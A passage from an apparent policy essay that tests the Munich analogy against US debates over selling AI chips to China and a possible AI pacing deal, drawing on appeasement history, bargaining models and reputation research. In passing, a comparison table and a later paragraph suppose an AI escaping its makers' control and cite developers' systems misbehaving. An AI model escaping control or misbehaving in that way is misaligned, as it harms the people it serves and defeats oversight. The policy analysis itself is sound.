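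Norrin Ripsman and Jack Levy dispute this in *Wishful Thinking or Buying Time?*. They argue that British leaders understood the Nazi threat and made concessions to gain time to rearm, not because they expected to prevent a war. By 1936 these leaders believed the balance of power had already moved in Germany's favour and that British rearmament would reverse the shift by the end of the decade. The documents offer some support for this view. In 1935 the Committee of Imperial Defence said it could foresee no time when Britain could fight Germany, Italy and Japan at once, and in December 1936 the senior official at the Foreign Office described its task as holding the situation until at least 1939.

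Chamberlain fits this account less well. In *Aftermath of Munich*, a thesis on British rearmament, Grimwood (1996) concludes that he meant to prevent the war, not postpone it. Four days after German troops entered Prague, Chamberlain wrote to one of his sisters that he never accepted that war was inevitable. Murray adds that after Munich one of Chamberlain's closest advisers warned against any change in defence policy, in case it provoked the Germans. A government mainly buying time should have wanted to rearm faster. Most likely, officials and military chiefs were buying time while Chamberlain hoped for peace, and the same concessions served both purposes.

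A separate dispute is about which side gained from the delay. The British figures below come from Grimwood and *The Eve of the War*, a chapter of Basil Collier's official history of British air defence (1957). The German figures come from Murray and the Czech figures from Record.

| | September 1938 | September 1939 |
|---|---|---|
| British squadrons with Hurricanes or Spitfires | 6, one only partly equipped | 26 |
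| British radar | Part of the east and south-east coast | Most of Britain |
| German armoured divisions | 3, with light tanks | 6, rising to 10 by May 1940 |
| Czech divisions facing Germany | 35 | None |
| Soviet Union | Treaty ally of Czechoslovakia | Hitler's partner in dividing Poland |

Britain's air defences improved a great deal after September 1938, when the country had only about a third of its planned anti-aircraft guns and its Hurricanes could not fire above 15,000 feet. Fighter production then rose sharply, to about a quarter above forecast, according to *The Eve of the War*. Murray gives the government little credit for this, because the factories were already ahead of their contracts and the Cabinet ordered more fighters only by extending a two-year contract to three years.

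On land, Germany gained more. Three of the ten armoured divisions that invaded France in May 1940 had Czech tanks, and the ten only just broke through. Murray doubts that the three armoured divisions Germany had in 1938 could have broken through. He also thinks the German economy could not have supported a major war that year. A German defence committee reported that autumn that economic catastrophe would have been inevitable if the crisis had continued past 10 October. Stalin's supplies helped Hitler withstand a British blockade in 1939, but they would not have done so a year earlier.

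Britain needed its new fighters so badly in 1940 because Germany had taken the French airfields, and the delay had helped Germany take them. In 1938 German bombers would have had to fly from Germany, and one air staff officer thought they could inflict only pinpricks on Britain. Ferguson concludes that September 1938 was the best moment to confront Hitler. He adds that Britain was losing gold throughout the period, so each year it was less able to afford a long war.

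The case against Chamberlain still has weak points. Most historians think Germany would have beaten the Czechs in 1938, and the French had no plan to attack. Even the number of German aircraft is uncertain. Record says that British intelligence counted 1,963 combat-ready fighters, bombers and dive-bombers when Germany had 1,194, but the table in *The Eve of the War* lists 1,998 serviceable aircraft of those types, with fully trained crews for about 1,570. On balance, though, the evidence favours Murray and Ferguson's view that delaying war by a year did Britain serious harm, whatever the reason for the delay.

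Chamberlain's Cabinet never properly considered what would happen if Britain gave up Czechoslovakia and then had to fight a year later. Oliver Stanley, the trade minister, raised the question, but so late that the military chiefs never finished studying it. A president who wanted to sell chips to China to gain time could ask what would happen if the United States sold them and then had to fight China anyway.

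Record argues that Hitler was both "unappeasable" and "undeterrable" because he wanted war. Threats could make him wait, but only his removal or a preventive war could have stopped him. Some German generals discussed a coup in 1938, so a firmer Britain might have helped to remove him, although nobody can know. If Record is right, the 1930s show that Britain should have fought earlier, on better terms. They do not support the objectors' premise that firmness would keep the peace with China. The lesson that carries over most easily is the narrower one that a country should not strengthen a rival it may have to fight.

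### Munich as a political argument

Leaders have usually drawn a broader lesson. They have cited Munich in crisis after crisis since 1945, with very different results:

- Korea, 1950: President Truman thought that communism was acting as Hitler and the Japanese had, and sent troops. They saved South Korea. When they advanced towards the Chinese border China entered the war, which ended in 1953 close to where it had started.
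- Suez, 1956: Eden, remembering appeasement, sent British troops to Egypt alongside the French. American financial pressure soon forced them out. Nasser kept the canal, and Eden resigned.
- Vietnam, 1965: President Johnson later said that by leaving he would have been "doing exactly what Chamberlain did". American troops left in 1973, and North Vietnam conquered the South in 1975. Communists also won in Laos and Cambodia, but the rest of Southeast Asia did not follow.
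- Iraq, 1990–91: The first President Bush compared Saddam Hussein's invasion of Kuwait with the aggression of the 1930s. A coalition drove the Iraqi army out within weeks of attacking.
- Iraq, 2003: Richard Perle, who chaired a Pentagon advisory board, compared an attack on Saddam with a pre-emptive strike on Hitler at the time of Munich. American forces overthrew Saddam, found no stockpiles of the weapons they had come for, and fought an insurgency for years.

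The comparison with the 1930s worked best in Korea and Kuwait, where an army had crossed a border to seize a neighbour. It worked worst when leaders applied it to Egypt's nationalisation of the Suez Canal, the war within divided Vietnam, and weapons that Iraq might one day have. Five cases prove little, but they suggest that the comparison is a poor guide to AI chip sales, which do not resemble an invasion.

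In *Analogies at War* (1992), a study of the American decisions on Vietnam in 1965, the political scientist Yuen Foong Khong explains how such comparisons mislead. Officials use a historical analogy to decide what kind of situation they face, how much is at stake and what to do, and then to judge whether a policy will work, whether it is morally right and what its dangers are. Officials who invoke Munich can answer all six questions before looking closely at the new case. Khong found that policymakers tended to choose analogies for superficial similarities and to keep them even after colleagues had pointed out important differences.

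A leader can take Munich seriously and still bargain. President Kennedy invoked the 1930s during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, then helped end the crisis by secretly promising to remove American missiles from Turkey. People who lived through the Second World War also did not all draw the same lesson from it. Western Europeans built institutions to make another war among themselves unnecessary, and The Japan Times' *Europeans draw wrong lesson from Munich* (2008) describes this approach as closer to Chamberlain's thinking than to Churchill's.

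Critics also use Munich against agreements. Senator Ted Cruz called President Obama's nuclear deal with Iran "the worst betrayal since Munich", according to The New Republic. Objectors to accommodating China use the comparison this way, since few of them want Washington to use force. If they are wrong, the immediate harm is lost sales and a missed chance to make AI safer, which is far less than the harm done by the Vietnam War. The harm would be much greater if refusal made a war more likely.

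### Munich and AI accommodation compared

| Feature | Munich, 1938 | AI accommodation, 2026 | Whom it favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is conceded | Another country's land and defences | Chips, the pursuit of a lead, or a matching limit | Objectors on chips, restrainers on a pacing deal |
| The rival's aims | Conquest, though few were sure of it | Disputed | Neither, until someone settles the dispute |
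| Balance of power | Britain thought itself weak and overstretched | The United States leads in chips and models | Mostly restrainers |
| Reversibility | None without war | Sales can stop, but delivered chips stay | Divided |
| Third parties | Czechoslovakia paid for the agreement | Taiwan gives up nothing directly | Restrainers, unless Taiwan enters the bargain |
| Nuclear weapons | Nobody had them | Both countries have them | Mostly restrainers |
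| Danger from the technology | Each side's bombs threatened the other | An AI that escaped control could harm both | Restrainers, if the danger is real |

Chip sales are less like the Munich agreement than like Germany's seizure of Czech arms six months later, because the sales and the seizure both add directly to a rival's strength. Grimwood calculates that captured Czech equipment armed 15 German infantry divisions, and Germany fielded 103 divisions of all kinds in 1939. Tang and Tran thought H200 sales could reach more than twice China's own yearly output of such chips, which would have been a proportionally larger addition. The objectors have a strong argument here, although Nvidia has since stopped shipping the chips.

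The H200 rule also resembles the naval agreement. Its cap on shipments to China, like the 35 percent ceiling on German tonnage, was high enough to work more like a permission than a limit, but Washington can lower its cap whenever it likes. A pacing deal would be less like the naval agreement because it would restrain the leading country too. It would also be harder to check, since a training run is easier to hide than a large warship in a dockyard. An arms deal can also do harm by dividing allies, as the naval agreement did when London surprised the French with it. Washington depends on the Netherlands to withhold chipmaking machines from China, so it would be unwise to surprise the Dutch with a deal.

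The rival's aims matter more than any other feature. Record thinks no state since 1945 has combined Hitler's military power, ambitions and willingness to gamble. In 2005 he wrote that the extent of China's ambitions in East Asia beyond Taiwan was unclear. He also quotes Stephen Rock, who argues that appeasement can work only if the rival is not unalterably committed to the behaviour in question and wants something the other state can safely give. If the rival acts out of fear, Rock thinks reassurance works best when the fear comes mainly from the other state's recent actions. American chip controls are recent actions, which supports the restrainers' case, but only to the extent that Beijing's fear comes from those controls.

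An objector can answer that Chamberlain also had no proof of Hitler's aims until Germany held Prague. This is a good argument for caution, but it applies to every rival whose intentions are uncertain, and most of them do not have aims like Hitler's.

The United States is in a stronger position than Britain was, and concessions from strength are less dangerous. Churchill, who had opposed appeasement in the 1930s, said in 1950 that appeasement from strength might be the surest and perhaps the only path to world peace. But Britain and France were stronger in 1938 than they believed, and their leaders used their supposed weakness as a reason to concede. American officials could similarly overestimate how much their dependence on Chinese rare earths weakens them. They could also misjudge whether delay helps them, as the British did.

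Once Czechoslovakia ceded its mountain fortifications to Germany in 1938, only war could get them back. Chips become obsolete, so a mistaken sale does less lasting harm than that loss did, unless China uses them to train models that give it a permanent advantage.

Czechoslovakia lost its defences because other governments bargained over them. None of the three forms of AI accommodation requires Taiwan to give up anything. Accommodation would resemble Munich much more if Washington weakened its support for Taiwan in return for a truce on chips or a promise about AI. Taiwan's chip factories, which make nearly all of the world's most advanced chips, also resemble the Skoda works. If Beijing gained control of them intact, it would gain far more than an H200 licence could give it.

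Nuclear weapons make a mistaken concession less likely to end in the conquest of the United States. Record notes that American nuclear weapons restrained the Soviet Union, while nothing comparable restrained Hitler. Nuclear weapons also rule out the kind of preventive war that might have stopped Hitler, so an objector who learned from the 1930s to strike early cannot apply that lesson to China.

The danger AI poses to both countries, that it could turn on its makers, has no equivalent in 1938. Yet fear of a new technology did play a part in appeasement. British leaders believed that German bombers could destroy London at the start of a war, though Germany had neither the aircraft nor a plan to do so. After one of his flights to see Hitler, Chamberlain told the Cabinet that he had imagined a bomber following the same course up the Thames. An objector could say that fear of runaway AI is likewise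 making Americans concede too much. The restrainers can reply that the Germans exaggerated their bomber force, whereas much of the evidence about AI comes from the developers' own systems misbehaving.

### 1914 and 1941

People who reject the comparison with Munich usually offer another. The same features look quite different in the three most common alternatives.

| Feature | July 1914 | Oil embargo, 1941 | Détente, 1970s |
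|---|---|---|---|
| What was conceded | Too little to avoid war | Nothing; Washington cut off supplies | Matching limits on missiles |
| The rival's aims | Still disputed | Conquest in Asia | Disputed |
| Balance of power | Close, with Germany afraid of Russia's growth | The United States far stronger | Rough nuclear parity |
| Reversibility | Mobilisation was hard to stop | Washington could have resumed sales | Treaties allowed withdrawal |
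| Third parties | Serbia and Belgium | The Dutch East Indies, which had oil | European allies under American protection |
| Nuclear weapons | None | None | Both sides |
| Danger from the technology | None comparable | None comparable | Accidental nuclear war |

In 1914 the murder of an Austrian archduke led within six weeks to a war between most of Europe's great powers. Germany's generals feared that Russia would soon be too strong to beat, and their war plan required a rapid attack on France as soon as Russia mobilised. Each government could describe its own preparations as defensive. A restrainer sees the same danger in a race where each country fears that the other will reach a decisive form of AI first and has little time to think. The comparison is weak on speed, because the AI race has no mobilisation timetable and Washington and Beijing have had four years to talk since the first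 chip controls.

The objectors can also answer that the war in 1914 was not an accident. The historian Fritz Fischer argued that Germany's leaders wanted to dominate Eastern Europe at Russia's expense, in which case reassurance might not have satisfied them. Britain also did little to deter them. Ferguson points out that it had committed itself to France and Russia without building the army it needed to keep that commitment. But he also thinks Britain could have stayed out of the war, because the Kaiser's Germany threatened it much less than Hitler's did. So even in his view, the right policy towards a rising Germany depended on how much it threatened Britain.

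The oil embargo is the closest match for chip controls, because the United States cut off something its rival could not easily replace. Japan had been at war in China since 1937 and moved into southern Indochina in July 1941. Washington responded by freezing Japanese assets, which soon stopped the sale of American oil, about four-fifths of Japan's supply. The Japanese navy had reserves for perhaps two years. Japan's leaders could withdraw from China, run out of fuel or seize the oilfields of the Dutch East Indies. They chose to seize the oilfields, and attacked Pearl Harbor that December to keep the American fleet from interfering. The equivalent risk today is that China, cut off from advanced chips, would try to seize Taiwan, where many of them are made.

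The objectors have two good answers. First, the embargo was a response to conquests that American oil and scrap metal had helped to supply for years, so it is at least as much a warning against selling to an aggressor as against refusing to sell. Second, China is under less pressure. A navy cannot operate without oil, whereas China has continued to build AI models under the controls and is building its own chip industry. A captured oilfield is also easier to use than a captured chip factory that depends on Dutch machines and foreign engineers. The comparison is still useful, but only as a warning that a sudden and complete cut-off, with terms that the rival will not accept, is more dangerous than a partial one.

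### Ferguson's case for détente

Ferguson makes the fullest argument for détente as the right comparison. Twenty years after he criticised Chamberlain, his Hoover Institution working paper *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security* (2026) called for an arms control agreement with China that covers AI.

Ferguson considers Beijing's fears rational. The United States is likely to reach the most powerful forms of AI first, and the Trump administration's declared aim is global dominance. In the spring Anthropic announced Mythos, a model that found serious flaws in some of the world's most widely used software. Anthropic estimated that others would need six to 18 months to match it. Ferguson compares this period with 1945 to 1949, when only the United States had the atomic bomb. Unless Xi trusts American self-restraint, he may be thinking of acting before an American cyberattack can cripple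 China.

The most obvious move would be against Taiwan. Ferguson thinks China could claim the right to collect customs duties on Taiwan's imports, which might make an invasion or blockade unnecessary. Washington would then have to decide whether to fight over the duties. He believes this crisis is closer than most experts assume, and that the United States is badly placed to meet it. The war with Iran used up large stocks of munitions, and since 2024 Washington has spent more on interest than on defence.

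He therefore wants the two countries to use their joint dominance of advanced AI to stop models as capable as Mythos from spreading, as the nuclear powers tried to stop the bomb from spreading in the 1960s. He expects China to be interested now because it is behind and feels vulnerable.

Of the four comparisons, détente fits AI best on nuclear weapons and the danger that the technology poses to both sides, but worst on the balance of power. Ferguson acknowledges that the Soviet Union was not ready to discuss limits until it had caught up in strategic forces. He thinks China will behave differently, but Salib's argument that Beijing would refuse a permanent second place is closer to the Soviet precedent. If Salib is right, a deal would have to offer China parity or a route to it, which is the concession the objectors fear most.

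The years of the atomic monopoly also support Ferguson less than he suggests. Stalin responded to American superiority by building his own bomb rather than attacking, but he did blockade West Berlin in 1948. If China claimed customs authority over Taiwan, that would be a similar test, because it would put pressure on an exposed place while leaving the other side to fire first. Truman supplied Berlin by air, rather than abandoning it or fighting his way in, until Stalin gave up. The airlift is a better example for the objectors than Munich, because firmness worked without starting a war.

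The objectors reply that Moscow took advantage of détente. The United States and the Soviet Union signed their first treaties limiting missiles and missile defences in 1972. The Soviet Union then backed the winning side in Angola's civil war and invaded Afghanistan. It also signed the convention banning biological weapons and secretly expanded its own programme. The missile limits held up much better, largely because satellites could count missile silos. A pacing deal would be safer the more it resembled those limits, but the dangerous parts of AI development may be as easy to hide as a biological laboratory.

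Ferguson never mentions Munich in the 2026 paper, but his earlier work raises a difficulty for its argument. In 2006 he rejected the defence that Britain was too overstretched and too short of money to confront Hitler, and argued that waiting made both problems worse. In 2026 he cites American debt and overstretch as reasons for restraint. He could reconcile these positions by saying that Hitler was bent on conquest and that Xi is acting largely out of fear. But in the 2026 paper he also describes Xi as a Marxist-Leninist who wants to surpass Mao as a dictator, and says that such leaders are paranoid. An objector could accept that description and still doubt that an agreement would reassure Xi.

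## Whether concessions invite further demands

The premise that concessions embolden China is about what Chinese officials learn from them. These officials cannot observe how much Washington would risk to refuse their next demand, and they have good reason to discount what American officials say about it, but they can see what Washington gives up. A sensible government would learn something from a concession, but how much depends on why Washington made it.

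### What Beijing could learn from a concession

Suppose China is considering a new demand. Let r be the chance that the United States resists, G what China gains if it does not, and C what China loses if it does. China presses the demand if

(1 − r)G > rC

Suppose G and C are equal and China estimates r at 0.6. The demand is then worth 0.4G − 0.6G, a loss, so China does not make it. If a concession persuades China that r is only 0.4, the same demand is worth 0.6G − 0.4G, and China makes it even though its aims have not changed.

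A fall in r, China's estimate of the chance that the United States will resist, does not always lead to a new demand. China expects to gain from a demand only when r is below G/(G + C), where G is its gain if the United States yields and C is its loss if the United States resists. If China would lose nine times as much from American resistance over Taiwan as it could gain there, it would attack only if it put r below 0.1, so a drop from 0.6 to 0.4 would not change its decision. But China loses almost nothing if its request for a better chip is refused, so it has reason to ask even when it expects a refusal. Concessions should therefore embolden a rival most when the next demand is risky but would not be ruinous if it failed, such as a new restriction on minerals. A request for more chips after a chip sale is weak evidence that the sale emboldened China, because China might have asked anyway.

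A concession should lower r only if an irresolute government was more likely to make it than a resolute one. Suppose China thinks Washington is equally likely to be resolute or irresolute, and that a resolute government would resist 90% of demands and an irresolute one 30%, so r is 0.6. If a resolute government had a 10% chance of making the concession and an irresolute one had a 50% chance, the concession lowers China's estimate of the chance that Washington is resolute to one in six, and r falls to 0.4. If both were equally likely to make it, r stays at 0.6.

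Resolute governments often make concessions when they get something in return. But such an exchange is a less reassuring explanation for a concession when the other side's part is to lift a threat, as it was in the Busan truce and, by Lutnick's account, in the H20 sales.

A rival also learns little about a government's resolve from a concession that matters little to that government, because even a resolute government would not fight over a trifle. This is a problem for Burnham's argument, since a resolute Washington might also have sold chips that hardly mattered. The argument works only if Beijing believes that Washington sold them out of fear for its trade.

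Concessions may also invite further demands for reasons other than perceived weakness. RANE (2025), a risk intelligence firm, predicted that the H20 sales would embolden Beijing to seek looser controls on high-bandwidth memory and other AI hardware, mainly because Trump likes to strike deals and China would therefore bring him a combination of threats and concessions. Believing that American controls are negotiable encourages Beijing to make offers, which Washington can refuse, but that belief is a poor guide to whether the United States would fight.

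Chips could also lead to further demands without any change in r. If r stays at 0.6 but the chips strengthen China enough to halve what it would lose if it met resistance, a further demand is worth 0.4G − 0.3G to China, which is positive, so China presses. James Fearon's *Bargaining Over Objects that Influence Future Bargaining Power* (1996) analyses concessions of this kind. They can end in a stable division or in salami tactics, where each concession helps the rival win the next. H200s are a concession of this kind if AI adds to military power, but a channel for reporting AI incidents is not. This mechanism is not, strictly, emboldening, and an objector who relies on it has to show how the chips would affect China's power.

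### Conceding to learn what a rival wants

A state that makes concessions can also learn about its rival. *Uncertainty, Shifting Power, and Appeasement* (Powell 1996) models a declining state, based on Britain in the 1930s, that does not know the aims of a rising rival. If those aims are limited, the declining state would rather concede than fight. If they are unlimited, it would rather fight, and should do so early because it is getting weaker. Standing firm at once gives it the best chance of winning a war but the greatest risk of fighting one it could have avoided. If it waits, it may learn which kind of rival it faces, since a rival with limited aims eventually stops making demands.

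In a simplified version of the trade-off, let q be the chance that the rival's aims are unlimited, W the harm from an unnecessary war, and L the extra harm from fighting later rather than now. Conceding is better when (1 − q)W > qL. Suppose q starts at 0.3, and each concession satisfies half of the rivals with limited aims and none of those with unlimited aims.

| | Chance that the rival's aims are unlimited | Concede if the loss from delay is less than |
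|---|---|---|
| At the first demand | 30 percent | 2.3 times the cost of an unnecessary war |
| At the second demand | 46 percent | 1.2 times |
| At the third demand | 63 percent | 0.6 times |

Each new demand is a reason to think that the rival will never be satisfied, so continuing to concede may be foolish even if the first concession was sensible. In Powell's equilibrium, the declining state generally makes a series of concessions even though it knows that the rival might be like Nazi Germany, because the alternative is to fight every rival that might be.

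The model gives less support to chip sales than it first seems to. Its declining state concedes to avoid a war, but refusing an export licence is very unlikely to start one, so Washington gains less by conceding. Chip sales would also reveal little about China's aims, because a security seeker and an expansionist state would both want the chips and have no reason to stop buying. Washington would learn more from an offer that only a security seeker would accept, such as a limit with intrusive inspections, although even a security seeker might refuse if it distrusted the inspectors.

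The model also assumes that the conceding state is in decline. Washington loses little by waiting to see what China does if the American lead in AI is growing, but it loses a lot if China is catching up, and selling China chips increases that loss.

*Explaining peace during long and rapid power shifts* (Frendem, Joseph and Spaniel, 2025) models a rising state that has to pay for each increase in its power and can choose to stop. In the model, appeasement means making the smallest concession that will avoid war while the rising state goes on arming. The declining state can instead offer a "grand bargain" that gives the rising state more than it could get by arming and fighting. The declining state repeats the offer as long as the rising state does not arm again, and goes to war if it does. The threat of war is credible when many further shifts in power lie ahead, because war would prevent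 all of them.

One example is the rivalry between Britain and Russia in Central Asia from 1869 to 1907. Britain made concessions for years as Russia's power grew. British leaders then seriously considered war before they reached a settlement.

This result does not require a peaceful rival, since Frendem and colleagues assume that China's motives are aggressive and that Washington knows it. A generous offer can still be rational if it stops the shift in power, while a series of small concessions that leave the rival free to keep arming may not be. The H200 licences look more like the small concessions, because China promised nothing about its own AI programme in return. A pacing deal is closer to the grand bargain, with Salib's threat to throttle China's AI development in place of war. But the bargain works in the model when each side can see perfectly whether the other has armed, and Washington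 might not see a hidden training run.

### Conceding to one rival to deter another

The usual case for standing firm is that other states are watching. Game theorists first worked it out for a chain store that faces possible competitors in many towns. A price war in any one town costs more than it is worth. But if competitors think there is even a small chance that the chain enjoys price wars, it can gain by fighting early, even if it doesn't enjoy them, to keep competitors in other towns away. If it lets the first competitor in, it reveals that it is weak, and the rest follow.

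*Rational Appeasement* adds the fact that fighting uses up strength. Treisman's model has a central state that knows whether it is strong or weak, and two challengers who don't know and decide one after the other whether to test it. Suppose the challengers think there is an 80 percent chance that the state is strong. If fighting does not wear the state down, it can deter the second challenger only by fighting the first whenever the stakes are between one and four times the cost of a fight. If one fight halves what the state could win in the next, then over almost all of that range it can deter the second challenger only by conceding to the first.

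In Treisman's analysis, strong states as well as weak ones would concede to the first challenger, to save their strength for the second. The second challenger therefore learns nothing about resolve from the concession, and it faces an opponent that has not already fought. Treisman also finds that a state has more reason to concede to its first challenger when the next one is more warlike, the reverse of the usual advice.

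Treisman's two examples are Britain and Spain. Britain gave way to the United States over Venezuela's border in 1895–96, when it was more worried about France and Russia. If the chain-store argument were right, France should then have pressed its claims. Instead, when French and British expeditions met at Fashoda in Sudan in 1898, the Royal Navy mobilised and France backed down. Spain under Philip IV, by contrast, fought for its reputation almost everywhere. Its campaigns in Italy used up money that its army in the Netherlands needed, and spending in the Netherlands fell from 39 million florins in 1621–25 to 29 million in the next five years. The Dutch stepped up their attacks and captured the Spanish treasure fleet in 1628. Treisman offers these cases as illustrations, not tests, and someone else could choose two empires that support the opposite conclusion.

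Today, his result is more useful for deciding whom to concede to than for defending concessions to China. Britain conceded to the Americans so that it could face more dangerous rivals. Washington's most dangerous rival is China, so the model would favour conceding to lesser challengers and saving munitions and money for Asia. A restrainer could reply that Washington might concede on chips so that it could hold firm on Taiwan. That would follow from the model if refusing to sell chips used up American strength, for example by provoking a minerals embargo that delayed weapons production. But chip sales also strengthen China, the state Washington would be trying to deter.

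Levine and Ohanian's *When to Appease and When to Punish* (2024) better fits cases where the same rival might come back for more. In their model, a challenger can make a small attack and then a larger one. Some challengers want only the small prize, so a defender that waits before punishing finds out which kind it faces. If breaking its promise to punish the larger attack would hurt the defender badly, it can let the small one pass without looking weak, and a challenger that was only probing does not attack at all. If breaking the promise would do the defender little harm, a strong defender may have to punish the small attack to prove that it is strong, and a weak one that lets the small attack pass suffers the larger one.

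They cite Turkey, which invaded Cyprus in 1974, met little response and had not attacked the Greek part of the island in the 49 years since. They also cite Russia, which seized Crimea in 2014 and attacked the rest of Ukraine in 2022. Washington could therefore sell an older chip at less risk if it had made selling the next one difficult. A law against Blackwell sales, such as the AI Overwatch Act, would be a stronger obstacle than a president's assurance.

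### What happened to states that backed down

The strongest statistical evidence for emboldening comes from Alex Weisiger and Keren Yarhi-Milo's *Revisiting Reputation* (2015). They used a record of 2,332 military incidents between countries from 1816 to 2001, including threats, shows of force and wars. For each pair of countries in each year, they asked whether one had started a dispute with the other, and whether the target had recently yielded in a dispute without using force. They assumed that the memory of yielding fades evenly over ten years. They controlled for the two countries' power, distance, alliances and political systems, and found:

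- A country that had yielded the year before was more than two and a half times as likely to face a challenge as one that had not yielded in ten years. After they allowed for how many disputes the country usually gets into, it was still more than twice as likely.
- Countries with no part in the original dispute also drew conclusions from it. They were about 60 percent more likely to challenge the country that had yielded.
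- Yielding over territory made a new territorial challenge more than fifteen times as likely. Yielding over other matters had a far smaller effect on territorial challenges, and it was not statistically significant.
- A country that had not fought and won in ten years was 50 percent more likely to face a challenge than one that had won the year before.
- Replacing the leader who had yielded made no clear difference.

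These differences are proportionally large, although the numbers are small because most pairs of countries have no military dispute in most years. The differences also held when the researchers compared each pair of countries only with itself in other years, and when they used a separate record of international crises.

Daryl Press reached a different conclusion by reading what leaders said to one another in private. In *The Credibility of Power* (Press 2004), he finds that German leaders in the 1930s believed British and French threats when the military balance favoured the Allies, and dismissed them when it shifted towards Germany. The Allies' record of keeping or breaking commitments did not determine whether German leaders believed them. If Press is right, Hitler's remark about the "worms" he saw at Munich is a misleading guide to how Germany made its decisions.

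Press's earlier thesis, *What causes credibility?* (2001), applies the same test to American and British records from the Berlin and Cuban crises of 1958 to 1962. The Soviet Union repeatedly made threats and backed down. If the reputation argument were right, its threats should have become less credible, but Western leaders took them more seriously as Soviet power grew. Yet the same leaders worried constantly about their own reputations. In a passage from *Calculating Credibility* (2005), quoted in The American Conservative's *The Politics of “Credibility”*, Press observes that leaders who ignore their enemy's past actions assume that the enemy is studying theirs. American officials who fear that Beijing will treat a chip licence as proof of weakness may be making the same assumption.

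Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo have a good reply. A country's past behaviour affects what its rivals think it cares about, so by the time a crisis starts, officials may talk only about interests and have forgotten how they came to their view. The effect of reputation should be easiest to see earlier, when a government is deciding whether to start a crisis. Their example is Argentina, which invaded the Falkland Islands in 1982 after its foreign minister concluded from Suez and Rhodesia that Britain would not fight over its former empire. Researchers who looked only at the weeks after the invasion would have missed this. The inference also hurt Argentina, because Britain fought and won.

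Their own study measures what countries did, not what their rivals believed, and *The Credibility Myth Revisited* objects that it therefore does not measure reputation at all. A country may yield because of a vulnerability that the statistics do not record, and rivals may challenge it later for the same reason. Comparing each pair of countries with itself over time controls for lasting weaknesses but not for new ones. A *War on the Rocks* article by the same author concedes that a state's record probably does influence how potential adversaries see it, but denies that the United States must intervene in one country to coerce another.

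The two sides disagree less than they seem to. Press's evidence is strongest on what leaders say during a crisis, and Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo's on how often crises begin. Both are hard to reconcile with the older belief, common in the Cold War, that giving way in one place weakens a country everywhere. The best reading is that yielding invites further challenges, mostly from the same rival and over the same kind of issue. Toughness does not fully solve this problem. Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo report that studies by Paul Huth and others found that conciliatory states fared worse in later disputes with the same rival, but that states that had bullied their opponents often did too.

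### From military crises to chip licences

None of the 2,332 incidents was a dispute over an export licence. The countries that yielded did so in military confrontations, whereas Washington relaxed its chip controls during a trade negotiation. In this research, resolve means a willingness to risk war. A government might give up chip controls to please its farmers or chipmakers and still be ready to fight over Taiwan.

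Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo counted only clear cases of yielding and left out compromises, because an observer could interpret a compromise either way. The Busan truce and a pacing deal are compromises, so the study gives no reason to expect that either would embolden Beijing. The H20 sales come closest to yielding, if Lutnick's account of them is right.

Some evidence comes from outside military crises. Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo wrote in War on the Rocks that governments that make concessions to separatist rebels are more likely to face new challenges than those that hold firm. They add that reputation also affects sovereign lending and economic sanctions. A rebel group that wins a concession by force is a poor model for a customer that wants to buy chips, but these findings make it harder to argue that reputation matters only in military crises.

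The finding about territory is probably the most useful one for AI. If concessions mainly invite demands of the same kind, selling H200s should lead to pressure for better chips, memory and chipmaking machines, as RANE predicted in 2025. It should do much less to persuade Beijing that it can take Taiwan. Pottinger and Gallagher's argument depends on the broader claim that weakness over one matter invites aggression over another, and the evidence for that is thin. The narrower claim is enough for those who object mainly to the loss of computing power, because further chip sales are themselves the harm they want to prevent.

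A pacing deal could embolden Beijing after both countries had signed it, if China broke a limit and Washington knew but did nothing. Chinese officials would then learn that they could break the next limit too. The evidence for emboldening is strongest in cases like this, where a state yields to the same rival over the same kind of issue. Washington would do better to sign only limits it is prepared to enforce, even if that means a less ambitious deal.

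### Allies and Taiwan

Beijing knows what it offered and threatened to get a concession. Other governments have to guess, so they may draw a conclusion from the concession that Beijing does not.

After Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026, the news site NOTUS asked a panel of experts what lasting effects the visit would have. Patricia Kim of the Brookings Institution was less worried about what the two governments had agreed than about Trump's later suggestion that arms sales to Taiwan were open to negotiation with Beijing. She thought China might see a temporary opportunity. If its leaders believe that Trump is unusually favourable to them and that his successor will not be, they have a reason to press Taiwan while he is in office. She expected more military and diplomatic pressure, though not necessarily an invasion. She also thought that treating Taiwan's security as a bargaining chip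 would make American allies wonder whether their own security was negotiable.

Her argument needs only a belief about one president, so it could hold even if America's general reputation were undamaged. But it is a forecast, and it concerns arms sales to Taiwan. Evidence about similar issues suggests that bargaining over those arms would be much more dangerous than bargaining over chips, because Beijing would learn something directly about the issue on which it might go to war.

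For *Remember Kabul?*, Kim, Byun and Ko (2023) ran survey experiments about the 2021 American withdrawal from Afghanistan with members of the public in the United States, South Korea and China. They found that people can become more confident in a great power's alliances after learning that it abandoned an informal partner in another region. A withdrawal can free money, equipment and attention for other allies, as Good Authority's *Did withdrawal from Afghanistan harm U.S. credibility?* explains. Americans responded differently to a reminder of the withdrawal than South Koreans and Chinese did, so policymakers in Washington may misjudge foreign opinion if they guess at it.

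These survey findings are less reassuring for Taiwan than for South Korea, which has a defence treaty with the United States. Taiwan, like Afghanistan, is an informal partner. A chip sale also doesn't free troops or weapons to defend anyone else. The surveys asked ordinary citizens, and the officials who decide whether to rely on Washington may think differently.

China can try to shape what Taiwan concludes. Within days of the fall of Kabul, Chinese state media were telling the Taiwanese that their defences would collapse within hours and that the American military would not come, according to Duck of Minerva's *Will Afghanistan Hurt U.S. Credibility?* (2021). This message could help Beijing whether or not Beijing believed it. If people in Taiwan believed it, they might spend less on defence or accept worse terms, and China could then pressure them more easily.

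Chip sales could have a similar effect on the countries that help enforce the controls. The Dutch government gives up sales when it keeps ASML's machines out of China, and it has less reason to do so if Washington is taking a share of Nvidia's revenue there. Dutch officials could reach that conclusion without thinking the United States weak, simply because it was asking them to give up revenue that it would not give up itself.

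## Whether a lost AI lead could be regained

If a concession emboldens Beijing, Washington can refuse the next request. Refusing later is little help if the first concession has already cost the United States something it cannot get back. The objectors' irreversibility premise combines three claims about that cost:

- Washington cannot recall a chip once it is in a Chinese data centre.
- The United States could not reopen a lead that China had closed.
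- A lead held for long enough becomes a decisive advantage, one that lets its holder impose its will on rivals.

The claim about chips is plainly true. The other two are much less certain and depend on how large the American lead is and what it consists of.

### The lead in late 2026

The United States is far ahead in compute but only months ahead in models. In its report on Huawei's plans, Epoch AI, a research group that measures the growth of AI, estimates how many chips Nvidia and Huawei will each make in 2026. It compares the chips by converting them into H100s, the Nvidia chip that began shipping in 2022.

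| | Nvidia | Huawei |
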